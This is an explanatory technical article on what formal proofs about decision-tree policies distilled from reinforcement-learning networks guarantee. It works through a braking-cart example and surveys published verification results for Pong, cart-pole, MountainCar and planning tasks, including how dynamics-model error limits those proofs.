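# What a proof about a distilled policy guarantees, and what it leaves open

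## What is a distilled policy, and what does a proof about one state?

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a program, called the agent, to act. The training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps the state an agent observes to the action it takes. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, which can do tasks such as coordinating drones or balancing a robot. But the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights what it will do in a situation it has not yet met. One response is to train a much simpler policy, usually a decision tree or a short program, to imitate the network, and then to prove with formal verification software that the simpler policy behaves safely. This simpler policy is a *distilled policy*. The network it imitates is the *original network*, which papers often call the oracle, the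 expert or the teacher.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, for example, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) started with networks that steer teams of five to seven communicating drones. They fitted a decision tree for each drone to 100,000 recorded decisions, then translated the trees into the input language of PRISM, a tool that computes probabilities for systems with random behaviour. On states not used in the fitting, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time, a share known as *fidelity*. PRISM could then compute, among other things, the probability that drones controlled by the trees collide.

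Whether a result like this is a guarantee about the trained agent depends on what the proof is about. To work that out, we need some terms and an example small enough to check by hand.

### States, actions and rewards

A cart rolls toward a wall. Its *state* is a pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in whole metres and v is the speed, an integer from 0 to 3. At each step the agent takes one of two *actions*. Braking lowers v by 1, but never below 0, and coasting leaves v unchanged. Then d decreases by the new v. If d drops below 0, the cart has crashed.

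An *episode* is one run from a start state until something ends it, such as a crash or a step limit. After each step the environment gives the agent a *reward*, a number the designer assigns to good and bad outcomes, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over an episode. For the cart, a natural reward is 1 for every step that ends without a crash.

The general model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The cart is the special case in which all those probabilities are 0 or 1. Fixing a policy leaves no choices to make. The policy and its environment then form a *closed loop*, in which each action affects the next state and so the next action. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic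 Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe the same step for random environments, where fixing a policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state at random with no choice of action.

Training the policy uses the reward, but verification does not need it, as Gross (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. A proof needs a property, such as "d never falls below 0", which somebody has to write down separately.

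### Why a tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the state, each comparing one feature with a fixed threshold, until it reaches a leaf that gives an action. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how each test cuts the state space parallel to an axis, so that the leaves divide it into boxes. The cart's tree has one test. If d ≤ 5 the cart brakes, and otherwise it coasts.

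Boxes are convenient for a proof because the action is constant inside each one. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), a system for verifying and repairing tree policies, uses this in its verifier. A tree with L leaves splits any box-shaped set of states into at most L pieces, without approximation. For each piece, the verifier only has to work out what the environment does under a single known action.

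A neural network also divides its states into regions, but these are much harder to work with. In the common design, each internal unit outputs the larger of zero and its input, so each unit has two regimes and a network of n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of regimes. Verifying such networks is NP-hard, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the worst-case computation required by exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network.

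*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives the classic reason for training a network first, even when the goal is a tree. A large enough tree can represent very complicated policies, but trees are hard to train by trial and error. On cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright, an older method that learns trees directly reached a reward of 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. A tree with three nodes can reach the full 200 if it is trained to imitate a network. The gap has since narrowed. The trees that König and colleagues repair come mostly from a newer method that trains them without a network to imitate, though distillation remains the way to get a tree when the network already exists.

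### How VIPER extracts a tree

The extraction algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, VIPER, works in rounds:

1. *Roll out.* Run a number of episodes and record every state they pass through. In the first round the original network drives. In each later round the most recent tree does.
2. *Label.* For every recorded state, ask the original network which action it would take there, whatever action the tree took. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
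3. *Reweight.* Draw a fresh training sample from the pool, choosing each state with probability proportional to what the worst possible action would cost there.
4. *Fit.* Train a new decision tree on the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree one split at a time.
5. *Repeat*, and at the end keep whichever tree did best in validation.

For the video game Pong the loop ran for 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

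Letting the tree choose actions during data collection matters because its mistakes lead it into states that the network would never have visited. If the network had chosen every action, those states would be missing from the training data, and the tree would have no example of how to recover. The idea comes from DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm that predates VIPER.

The reweighting is VIPER's own contribution. Write V(s) for the total reward still to come from state s if the original network acts until the end of the episode, and Q(s, a) for the total if the agent first takes action a and the network acts after that. The weight of a state is

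w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the loss from one worst-possible action. Suppose a network for the cart stops in time whenever stopping is still possible, and ten steps remain. At (20, 3) either action is harmless, so V and both Q-values equal 10 and the weight is 0. At (5, 3) the network brakes and collects all 10. Coasting instead puts the cart at (2, 3), and even full braking from there gives (0, 2) and then a crash, for a total of 2. The weight is 8. The tree therefore sees (5, 3) often during training and (20, 3) not at all, which is sensible if the aim is to get the dangerous decisions right with few nodes. Some training methods produce a network without Q-values, and VIPER then uses the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action.

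Bastani and colleagues built an artificial problem to show that choosing a policy by how often it agrees with the best plan can produce a bad policy. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best plan is to walk left almost to the end and then step down, for a reward of T. A policy that always goes left agrees with this plan at every state but one, yet it misses the step down and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the plan at nearly every state, but it reaches the other end and earns within one point of T. An algorithm that counts disagreements selects the first policy, while one that weights each disagreement by the reward it loses selects the second. The weighting also produced smaller decision trees. VIPER, which uses it, needed 769 nodes for a perfect score at Pong, compared with 7,967 for unweighted DAgger.

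A theorem supports the weighting for learners with a convex training loss. Given enough rounds, the imitator's total reward over T steps falls short of the network's by at most T times the weighted training loss, plus a lower-order term, with high probability. The loss of a decision tree is not convex, so the theorem does not cover trees, and VIPER uses the method as a heuristic. Any assurance about the tree must therefore come from checking the finished tree.

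### A guarantee with five blanks

What a verifier proves about a finished tree is a conditional, and it helps to write it as a form to fill in:

> The policy ___ satisfies the property ___ under the dynamics model ___, with states described by ___, from the start states and for the horizon ___.

The first blank takes one exact policy, including every threshold. The second takes the *dynamics model*, the mathematical description of how states change under actions, which the proof uses in place of the real environment. The third defines what counts as a state, which is a pair of integers for the cart and a short list of positions and velocities extracted from the screen image for Pong. The fourth takes the set of starting points and the *horizon* H, the number of steps the guarantee covers. König and colleagues list much the same dependencies as limits of their method, and regard most of them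 as common to all formal verification. Their proofs hold for one policy and one environment model, require the dynamics to be known, and cover only a fixed number of steps.

Let f be the dynamics model and π the policy, so that sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)). A safety guarantee means that for every start state s₀ in the set S₀ and every t ≤ H, the state sₜ lies in the safe set. Other guarantees replace safety with a different property, for example that every run reaches a goal by step H or, if the model includes randomness, that with probability at least 0.99 a robot reaches its goal without a collision.

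Some properties, called *open-loop properties*, omit the dynamics and the horizon from the form because they concern only the policy's input-output map. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, whose policy must never choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a small error of the true one. Because such a property omits the dynamics and the horizon, proving it doesn't rule out a crash after a series of individually acceptable actions.

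The original network has no blank of its own, which is the short reason why the proof stops at the tree.

### Three ways to fill in the form

For a *satisfiability check*, an engineer writes one formula that combines the start states, H successive steps of policy and dynamics, and the negation of the property. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles logic mixed with arithmetic, then searches for numbers that make the formula true. Any such numbers describe a run that breaks the property. If the solver proves that none exist, the property holds.

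*Reachability analysis* begins with all the start states and computes, one step at a time, a set containing every state the closed loop could be in at that step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the property holds. An overlap does not prove a violation, because the computed sets may include states the closed loop cannot reach.

*Probabilistic model checking* applies when the dynamics model includes randomness. The software builds the Markov chain that the policy produces and solves equations for the probability that the property holds. The result covers all possible runs and is exact up to a small numerical error, whereas simulation can only estimate the probability from a sample of runs.

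The choice between the first two depends largely on how hard they are to solve. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares a single formula for the whole horizon with a chain of shorter problems. Each problem in the chain encloses the reachable states in a rectangle, and the next problem starts from that rectangle. The chain is often easier to solve, but the unreachable states included in each rectangle carry over into the next, so the final sets can be too loose to prove anything.

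This kind of looseness can prevent a method from proving a property that holds, but it doesn't make the method's proofs wrong. A method is *sound* if it never declares a property proved when the modelled system can violate it, and a method that errs only by overestimating the reachable states is sound. König and colleagues write that a "safe" verdict from their tool is a proof, while an "unsafe" verdict may be mistaken.

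### The braking cart, proved safe

The cart's tree brakes when d ≤ 5 and otherwise coasts. To prove that it never crashes we need an *invariant*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside it. A good candidate comes from the braking distance. A cart at speed v that brakes at every step travels (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 0 = v(v−1)/2 metres before it stands still. So consider the set of states with

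d ≥ v(v−1)/2.

This requires d ≥ 0 at speeds 0 and 1, d ≥ 1 at speed 2, and d ≥ 3 at speed 3. No state in the set is a crash, since the right-hand side is never negative. The proof must still show that one step from any state in the set leads to a state in the set.

*If the tree brakes and v ≥ 1*, the new speed is v−1 and the new distance is d − (v−1). Since d ≥ v(v−1)/2, the new distance is at least v(v−1)/2 − (v−1) = (v−1)(v−2)/2, which is the minimum distance in the set at speed v−1.

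*The tree brakes, and v = 0.* Nothing changes, and the cart stays where it is.

The tree coasts only when d ≥ 6. The speed is at most 3, so the new distance is at least 3 metres, which is the most that the set requires at any speed.

By induction, a cart that starts in the set stays in it forever and never crashes. From (20, 3) the run is

(20,3) → (17,3) → (14,3) → (11,3) → (8,3) → (5,3) → (3,2) → (2,1) → (2,0),

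with five steps of coasting and three of braking, and the cart stops at d = 2.

The full result is that the tree with threshold 5 never lets d fall below 0, over an unlimited horizon, from any start state with d ≥ v(v−1)/2. It holds under the cart's dynamics as defined above, for whole-metre distances and integer speeds. The invariant is what extends the proof to an unlimited horizon. Control engineers use the same device for continuous systems and call it a *barrier function*. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a certificate that a system starting on the safe side of a boundary never crosses it. For the cart, v(v−1)/2 − d serves as the barrier function, and the safe side is where it is zero or negative.

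The set is also as large as any policy could make it. The only states with d ≥ 0 outside it are (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) and (2, 3), and from each of them the cart hits the wall even if it brakes at every step.

A small change to the policy can break the proof. If the threshold is 4 instead of 5, the coasting case fails because the tree now coasts at d = 5. The run from (20, 3) reaches (5, 3) as before, then coasts to (2, 3), brakes to (0, 2) and crashes on the eighth step. A proof for this altered tree from the same start with H = 7 would still succeed, and it would be correct.

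An SMT solver can do the induction by checking whether any state inside the set has a successor outside it. For threshold 5 no such state exists, so a formula about a single step proves that a system starting in the set never leaves it. For threshold 4 the solver would return (5, 3) as a counterexample. Software engineers prove facts about code in the same way. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction to these solvers, proves a statement about what a line of code does by showing that the statement's negation has no solution.

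Reachability analysis would treat many starting states together. For example, it could begin with all carts at speed 3 between 17 and 20 metres from the wall. After four steps of coasting, they are 5 to 8 metres away, and the tree's threshold splits the set. The cart at 5 metres brakes, while those at 6, 7 and 8 coast for one more step. Every cart brakes from then on, and all of them stop between 0 and 2 metres from the wall.

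Probabilistic model checking adds little when the cart's dynamics are deterministic. Suppose instead that the brake in the dynamics model fails one time in ten, independently at each step, and that a failure leaves the speed unchanged. Starting from (20, 3), the cart now crashes with probability 0.118 under the tree's control. Most of that probability comes from the first use of the brake, at (5, 3), where a single failure puts the cart at (2, 3), and it can no longer avoid a crash.

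## What has been proved about distilled policies so far?

The proof for the braking cart has an unlimited horizon and covers every start state from which any policy could stop in time. Published proofs about distilled policies rarely cover as much. Most concern small games, planning problems and standard control exercises. The best-known are from 2018, when Bastani and colleagues checked several trees they had extracted with VIPER.

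### A tree that never loses at a simple Pong

Bastani and colleagues had no dynamics model for the Atari version of Pong, so they wrote a simpler game in which a wall replaces the opponent. A ball bounces without friction off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle 8 units long moves along the bottom. The property to prove is that the paddle never misses the ball. A network trained on this game averaged the maximum score, 250 steps without a miss, over 50 games. VIPER distilled the network into a 31-node tree that also played perfectly.

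Proving that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts, requires checking only 40 steps. The ball's vertical speed is constant, and Bastani and colleagues assumed that it is at least 1 unit per step. A ball that starts in the upper half of the screen therefore needs at most 40 steps to fall, bounce off the paddle and return to the upper half. The game is then back in the original set of start states, so the same argument applies to the next 40 steps, and so on without limit.

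Both the ball's movement and the tree's choices are linear within regions of the state space, so 40 steps of the game can be written as one formula made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The SMT solver Z3 found values that break the property. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it, even though the tree had a perfect score.

Bastani and colleagues studied the counterexample by hand and found two repairs. The first adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly. The second lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9 and leaves the tree unchanged. Z3 found no counterexample after either repair, and every check took just under 5 seconds. In terms of the five blanks, the first repair changes the policy and the second changes the dynamics model, so the tree exactly as VIPER extracted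 it is safe only in the game with the longer paddle.

The original network does not lose from the start state where the tree lost, but Bastani and colleagues say they had no way of knowing whether it loses from other start states.

### Tree ensembles with no step limit

Proofs with an unlimited horizon are also possible for larger systems if their state spaces are finite. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues trained tree ensembles to imitate neural networks on several planning problems. A tree ensemble adds up the scores that several trees give each action and takes the action with the highest total. One of the problems, Beluga, comes from logistics at Airbus. Aircraft parts arrive in any order, the factory requests them in an order that the policy cannot predict, and the policy can store parts in racks in the meantime.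 A state is unsafe if every rack is full. The property is that no run from any permitted start state reaches an unsafe state before the policy has sent every part to the factory.

In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller later checked 30 of these ensembles with a different method. Their program runs an exact reachability analysis until no new states appear. The search must end because each variable is an integer between fixed limits. If it ends without reaching an unsafe state, the policy is safe for any number of steps, and the set of states found serves the same purpose as the invariant in the cart proof.

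Of the 30 ensembles, 28 are safe and one is unsafe. The last is undecided, though Schubert and Höller showed that it has no unsafe path of up to 28 steps. Their best method took 12 seconds or less for 25 ensembles and about 24 minutes for the slowest one it finished. Jain and colleagues had already discarded any teacher or ensemble that reached an unsafe state in simulation, so the 28 safe ensembles do not show that distillation usually produces safe policies.

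Jain and colleagues also verified ensembles for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that measures its distance to obstacles and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Its sensor readings change in a nonlinear way, so the dynamics model replaces each exact reading with a range of possible outcomes that includes it. The property to verify is that the robot never drives into an obstacle when it starts a given number of steps from the nearest one. One of the two teacher networks violates this property, but the ensembles that imitate that network are safe because they turn at the last step before the wall, while the network drives on. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged the trees to differ from their teacher. In the simple Pong game, by contrast, the tree failed where the network did not.

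### Ten steps of cart-pole

Cart-pole is harder to verify than the simple Pong game because its equations of motion are nonlinear. Its state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole upright, and extracted the three-node tree that earns the full 200 points, one per step of an episode.

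To simplify the verification of this tree, they replaced the equations with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. They also checked only the first 10 steps, although the property they wanted should hold for an unlimited number of steps. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays within a chosen angle for those 10 steps, from every start state in which all four variables lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

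Ten steps last a fifth of a second in the standard version of the task. Under its equations, a policy that pushes the cart the same way at every step tips an upright pole past the usual limit of 12 degrees on the ninth step. A ten-step proof can therefore rule out the crudest policies, but it is weak evidence that a policy can balance a pole.

Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, used the same property, horizon and linear approximation for a more flexible kind of distilled policy, in which a linear rule selects one of several small trees in each state. All the policies they checked passed. The checks took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds for policies with two trees and up to 336 seconds for those with eight. On cart-pole, one of these policies reduces to a single test, yet the proof still covers only the first 10 steps. The policy pushes right if 2.18 times the position plus 7.22 times the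 velocity plus 20.64 times the angle plus 25.33 times the angular velocity exceeds −1, and otherwise pushes left.

### High scores and failed proofs

König and colleagues investigated what happens after step 10. They used VIPER to extract 21 cart-pole trees from a network, with size limits ranging from 2 to 128 leaves, and tried to verify them for 200 steps under the standard nonlinear equations, but none passed. For 20 of the 21, a search through 100 million random start states found actual runs in which the pole fell too far or the cart left its permitted area before step 200.

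Some of these trees were poor policies, so the high-scoring policies are more interesting. König and colleagues selected three of the distilled trees and three policies they had trained directly, without a network to imitate. All six had an average return of at least 490 out of a possible 500. The verifier proved all six safe for the first 10 steps but did not prove any of them safe for 200. For one policy, the proof reached only step 27.

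The reward here matches the safety property, since the agent earns a point at every step until it enters an unsafe state. But the return is an average over sampled start states, while the proof has to hold for every start state. One of the high-scoring distilled trees fails from 12 of the 100 million sampled start states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 random episodes has about one chance in 8,000 of including a failure.

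However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than an observed failure. König and colleagues found real failures for two of the six policies, both distilled. For the other four, the only evidence is that the verifier either reported a possible violation, which may be a false alarm, or ran out of memory.

### Longer proofs through retraining

König and colleagues' system, VESPA, uses failed proofs to improve the policy. Its verifier splits boxes of states along the tree's thresholds and moves the pieces forward one step at a time, enclosing each result in a new box. If a box extends outside the safe set, VESPA traces that part back through earlier steps (ten for cart-pole) to find a region that led to the violation. Reinforcement learning then resumes, with about half of the practice episodes starting in such regions and the rest in the usual start states. The verifier checks the new tree, and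 on cart-pole VESPA keeps it if the proof reaches at least as far as before.

On cart-pole, the mean number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 over 48 runs. The second figure is a lower limit because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of them. Retraining without the counterexamples reached at least 85.2 steps, but took ten rounds to get as far as VESPA did in two. No tree passed verification for all 200 steps. As the proofs grew longer, the mean return fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suggest it fell because the retraining episodes ended at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps.

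The starting figure of 63.8 covers only trees for which the verifier reported a violation before it ran out of memory, a condition that excluded 13 training runs. The figure also depends partly on how loose the boxes are. The median new box is at most 0.02% wider than it should be, but the error builds up because a box that barely crosses a threshold splits in two, and the extra sliver follows a different action. Marzari and colleagues describe a similar growth with the horizon in reachability analysis of neural networks. König and colleagues tested the effect by cutting the part of the start region that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the proof had originally failed, so a tree may stay safe for longer than its verified number of steps.

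The second benchmark, MountainCar, produced complete proofs. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to swing back and forth to build up speed. The property is that the car reaches the top of the right-hand hill within 200 steps, starting from rest at any position in the standard start range. König and colleagues divided this range into 16,384 slices and checked each one separately. None of the 12 initial trees passed, and on average the verifier proved the property for 55.7% of the slices. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs had produced a tree proved for the whole range, compared with 46 of 60 without counterexamples. The mean return rose from 84 to 92. Earlier proofs on this benchmark had covered only 15–30% of the start positions.

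The retrained trees in both experiments were never trained to imitate a network. VESPA could start from a distilled tree, since it does not depend on where the tree came from. But its retraining has no term that rewards agreement with the original network, so a distilled tree could come to agree less with its teacher as it became easier to prove safe.

### Stability needed a different teacher

*Stability* means that the system settles at a target state, here with the pole upright and everything at rest, from any start state close enough to the target. This is a stronger requirement than keeping the pole from falling, since a pole can wobble forever without falling. Bastani and colleagues tried to verify stability for a second cart-pole tree, which they had extracted from a network trained only to keep the pole up. The tree got a perfect score of 200, but neither the tree nor the network was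 stable, because the training reward was the same whether or not the pole wobbled.

They then replaced the teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a method from control engineering that calculates actions from the equations of motion and has a stability guarantee for the linear approximation of those equations. The tree extracted from this controller also has one test, but each leaf contains a linear function of the state instead of a fixed action.

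The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a function V that is zero at the target, positive at every other state in the region, and decreasing along every run, so a run has to approach the target. For cart-pole, V is a quadratic function of the four state variables. An optimisation program searched for the largest ρ such that V decreases at every state where V is at most ρ, except the target. This took 3.9 seconds, and the resulting region includes every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. The dynamics model was a degree-5 Taylor approximation, a polynomial that closely follows the true equations near the target.

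Only one leaf of the tree applies near the target, so the calculation treats the policy as that leaf's linear function. Bastani and colleagues then restrict the stable region to the states that belong to the leaf, which form a box. This restriction is not enough, because a run that starts in the box could leave it before settling, and the other leaf would then apply. The argument is complete if the start states lie in a smaller region, also of the form V ≤ some constant, that fits inside the box.

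### Robustness at five states

For Atari Pong, where they had no dynamics model, Bastani and colleagues checked an open-loop property called *local robustness*. A policy is robust at a state, up to a distance ε, if it takes the same action at every state whose features all differ by at most ε. Checking this for a tree means finding the nearest leaf with a different action. They checked the 769-node tree at five random states. The largest ε for which the tree was robust ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds.

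For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four of them and had not finished after an hour at the fifth, even though it located ε only to within 0.1. They ran this test on a separate network trained on the same seven features as the tree, not on the tree's teacher, which takes screen images as input. The times therefore show that trees are faster to check, but they don't measure the teacher's robustness. The result for the tree covers only the surroundings of five states and does not establish that the action taken there is a good one.

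### The results side by side

The table fills in the form for each of these results. Other proofs cover trees in continuous time, the random dynamics of Farooq and Iqbal's drones, and short programs that drive a simulated racing car.

| Policy | Property | Dynamics model | Start states | Horizon | Distilled from a network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Pong, 31-node tree after repair | Ball never gets past the paddle | Exact rules of the game | Ball in the upper half, vertical speed 1 to 2 | Unlimited | Yes, but with an added test or a longer paddle |
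| 28 tree ensembles for planning problems | No unsafe state before the goal | Exact rules of the planning problem | All states that meet the start condition | Unlimited | Yes |
| Turtlebot tree ensembles | Robot never drives into an obstacle | Ranges that include the true sensor readings | A given number of steps from the nearest obstacle | Unlimited | Yes |
| Cart-pole, 3-node tree and tree mixtures | Pole stays within a chosen angle | Linear approximation | All variables within 0.05 of zero | 10 steps | Yes |
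| Cart-pole, three high-scoring VIPER trees | Pole within 12 degrees, cart within 2.4 units of the centre | Standard equations, over-approximated | All variables within 0.05 of zero | At least 10 steps, but not 200 | Yes |
| Cart-pole, VESPA trees | Same as the row above | Standard equations, over-approximated | All variables within 0.05 of zero | At least 92.7 steps on average | No |
| MountainCar, VESPA trees from 53 of 60 runs | Car reaches the hilltop | Standard equations, over-approximated | At rest, anywhere in the standard range | 200 steps | No |
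| Cart-pole, stable tree | System settles at the target | Degree-5 Taylor approximation | All variables within 0.03 of zero | Unlimited | No, from a model-based controller |
| Atari Pong, 769-node tree | Same action at all nearby states | None | Five states | A single decision | Yes |

Distilled policies have safety proofs with no time limit mainly where the dynamics model is exact by definition, as in a game or a planning problem. The Turtlebot is the exception, and its model had to allow for more outcomes than can really happen. On cart-pole, where the model is a physical system's equations, no distilled tree in the table has a proof for a full 200-step episode. The longest cart-pole proofs are for trees trained without imitating a network.

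The table also includes several policies that failed their first check. Bastani and colleagues added a test to the Pong tree and gave the cart-pole tree a new teacher, while König and colleagues retrained their trees on the counterexamples. These repairs make sense if the goal is a safe controller, because the repaired tree is the policy that will run. They are less helpful for judging whether the original network is safe, since a repair can make the proof succeed by changing behaviour the tree had copied from the network.

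## What happens to the proof if the world does not follow the dynamics model?

Nearly every row of that table depends on a dynamics model. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) notes that proofs about a robot transfer to the real machine if the model represents it adequately, and that any model deviates from the real machine to some extent. If the real system deviates from the model, the proof remains valid because it shows only that the policy satisfies the property under the model, but it implies nothing about the real system.

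### A brake that responds one step late

Suppose the cart's brake has a delay, so that each command takes effect one step after the tree gives it. The tree still brakes when d ≤ 5. From (20, 3) the cart coasts to (5, 3) as before, and there the tree commands braking. But the command that takes effect at this step is the previous one, from (8, 3), which was to coast. The run continues

(5,3) → (2,3) → (0,2) → crash.

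The earlier safety proof contains no mistake. It assumes that braking at (5, 3) leads to (3, 2), and with this brake it doesn't.

Braking at d ≤ 8 restores safety, but the proof must add the pending command to the state, because distance and speed alone no longer determine what happens next. If the pending command is to brake, the cart needs d ≥ v(v−1)/2, as before. If it is to coast, the cart first travels another v metres, so it needs d ≥ v(v+1)/2, which is at most 6. These two conditions define an invariant. When the tree coasts, d is at least 9, so at least 6 metres remain one step later. When it brakes, the next state has a braking command pending, and the remaining distance is enough for that case. A threshold of 7 would be too low, because the cart would coast at (8, 3) and crash as it did with a threshold of 5.

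Real brakes have such delays. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) measured a car brake on a test bench and found that its hydraulic unit takes 0.14 seconds to respond. A car at 100 km/h travels almost 4 metres in that time. The delay lasts nine steps of their model, so the model's state includes the last nine pressures, just as the cart's state needs to include the pending command.

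### How a small error grows

A model can also have the right structure and be slightly wrong at every step. Let F be the closed loop in the model, so that F(s) = f(s, π(s)), and let G be the real closed loop. Suppose that F(s) and G(s) never differ by more than η, and that F stretches the distance between any two states by at most a factor L, the *sensitivity*. If both systems start in the same state, the gap eₜ between them satisfies

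eₜ₊₁ ≤ η + L·eₜ.

The first term is the error the model makes at this step, and the second is the old gap after the dynamics have stretched it. Since e₀ = 0, repeating the inequality gives

eₜ ≤ η(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) = η(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1) when L ≠ 1.

With L = 1.05 and η = 0.001, the bound on the gap is about 0.013 after 10 steps and about 346 after 200. If these distances were angles in radians, the bound would reach cart-pole's 12-degree limit at around step 50.

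If every state in the modelled run stays at least a distance m from the unsafe region, the real system is safe for as long as the bound is below m. A ten-step proof, such as the one for VIPER's cart-pole tree on a linear approximation, can therefore hold despite a small error in the model, but it guarantees little about a run of 200 steps.

This is the worst case, in which the errors all act in the same direction and every step multiplies the gap by the full factor L. A stabilising controller brings neighbouring runs closer together, which can keep L below 1 for a suitable measure of distance. The gap then never exceeds η/(1 − L), however long the system runs. For L = 0.95, this limit is 0.02.

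A tree policy can assign very different actions to two states on either side of a threshold, however close they are, so no finite L covers the whole closed loop. The bound applies while the real and modelled runs take the same actions. Whenever their actions differ, the bound needs an extra term for the effect of the difference.

### Between the samples

A physical system also keeps moving between the moments at which the policy reads its state. A drone could be inside a safe corridor at every reading and leave it briefly in between, and a proof in discrete time would miss the violation. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, developed the first method that verifies tree policies without this gap. In their setup the tree reads the state at regular intervals, and each action stays fixed until the next reading. For each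 interval the method does the following:

1. *Enclose the motion.* Take a set of states that all receive the same action, and compute a polynomial in time, plus an error interval, that encloses every path the system can follow.
2. *Check safety.* Evaluate the polynomial over the whole interval. The resulting set contains every state the system can pass through, so if it misses the unsafe region, no violation can hide between readings.
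3. *Consult the tree.* Evaluate the polynomial at the end of the interval and pass that set down the tree. Where a threshold cuts the set, split it, enclose each part in a box and continue with both.

As in Schubert and Höller's search, the proof extends to unlimited time once an interval begins with no new states.

The largest experiment used a drone with a six-dimensional state. Schilling and colleagues fitted a 177-node tree to 500 decisions of a neural network, then proved that the drone reaches its goal within 30 readings and never leaves the corridor. They give the verification time as 84 seconds in one part of the paper and 6.5 minutes in another. Earlier researchers had verified the network itself, but they had to split the start states into 16 subsets, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes.

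For cart-pole, Schilling and colleagues verified a five-node tree extracted with VIPER. They computed 25 intervals of 0.02 seconds, after which no new combinations of angle and angular velocity appeared. The pole therefore stays within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of upright forever, whereas the earlier proof for a VIPER tree covered ten steps. But the property is narrower than the one König and colleagues checked, because it does not limit the cart's position. Schilling and colleagues could ignore the cart's position and velocity because neither the tree nor the equations for the pole use them. Those equations assume a frictionless track. With friction, the pole's motion would depend on which way the cart was moving, and the argument would need more work.

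The method failed in a preliminary attempt on a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down. Schilling and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can answer the unlimited-time question for every tree, even when the action alone determines how the state changes.

Modeling time as continuous removes one source of model error but leaves the others. For example, the method assumes that the tree's action takes effect the instant the tree reads the state. A continuous-time proof for the cart would therefore fail to transfer to the delayed brake, as the discrete-time proof did.

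### One proof for many models

If the exact dynamics are uncertain, a verifier can check the policy against several models at once. The cart that brakes at d ≤ 8 is safe both with and without the delay. But it is more cautious, so when there is no delay, it stops 5 metres from the wall instead of 2.

A *bounded disturbance* lets one proof cover infinitely many models. The dynamics become sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + wₜ, and the proof must hold for every sequence of disturbances wₜ within a stated limit. (Disturbances can also represent sensor errors or differences between two policies.) If the limit is at least as large as the model's one-step error, the proof covers the real system. But the proof must also allow for the worst disturbance at every step, which is too pessimistic for some errors. To cover the delayed brake, for example, the model would have to let a disturbance cancel the braking at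 any step. Disturbances could then cancel it at every step, and no policy is safe with a brake that never works.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) use more structured families of models. One example in the second paper is a train that must stop before a fixed point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. A single proof covers all their possible values. It uses a lower limit on θ and an upper limit on φ to calculate the weakest braking the train could have, and from that the distance needed to stop.

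Suppose a train is travelling at 20 m/s and the controller can command braking at 1 m/s². If the command were exact, the train would stop in 200 metres. If we know only that θ is at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking is only 0.7 m/s², and the train must allow 286 metres. As measurements during operation tighten these limits, the controller can brake later. The guarantee is probabilistic because the measurements are noisy. It also applies to a controller with a *shield*, a program that overrides any action it cannot prove safe, and would not apply to a distilled policy running alone. The family of models also leaves out brakes that respond late, because no constant values of θ and φ describe them.

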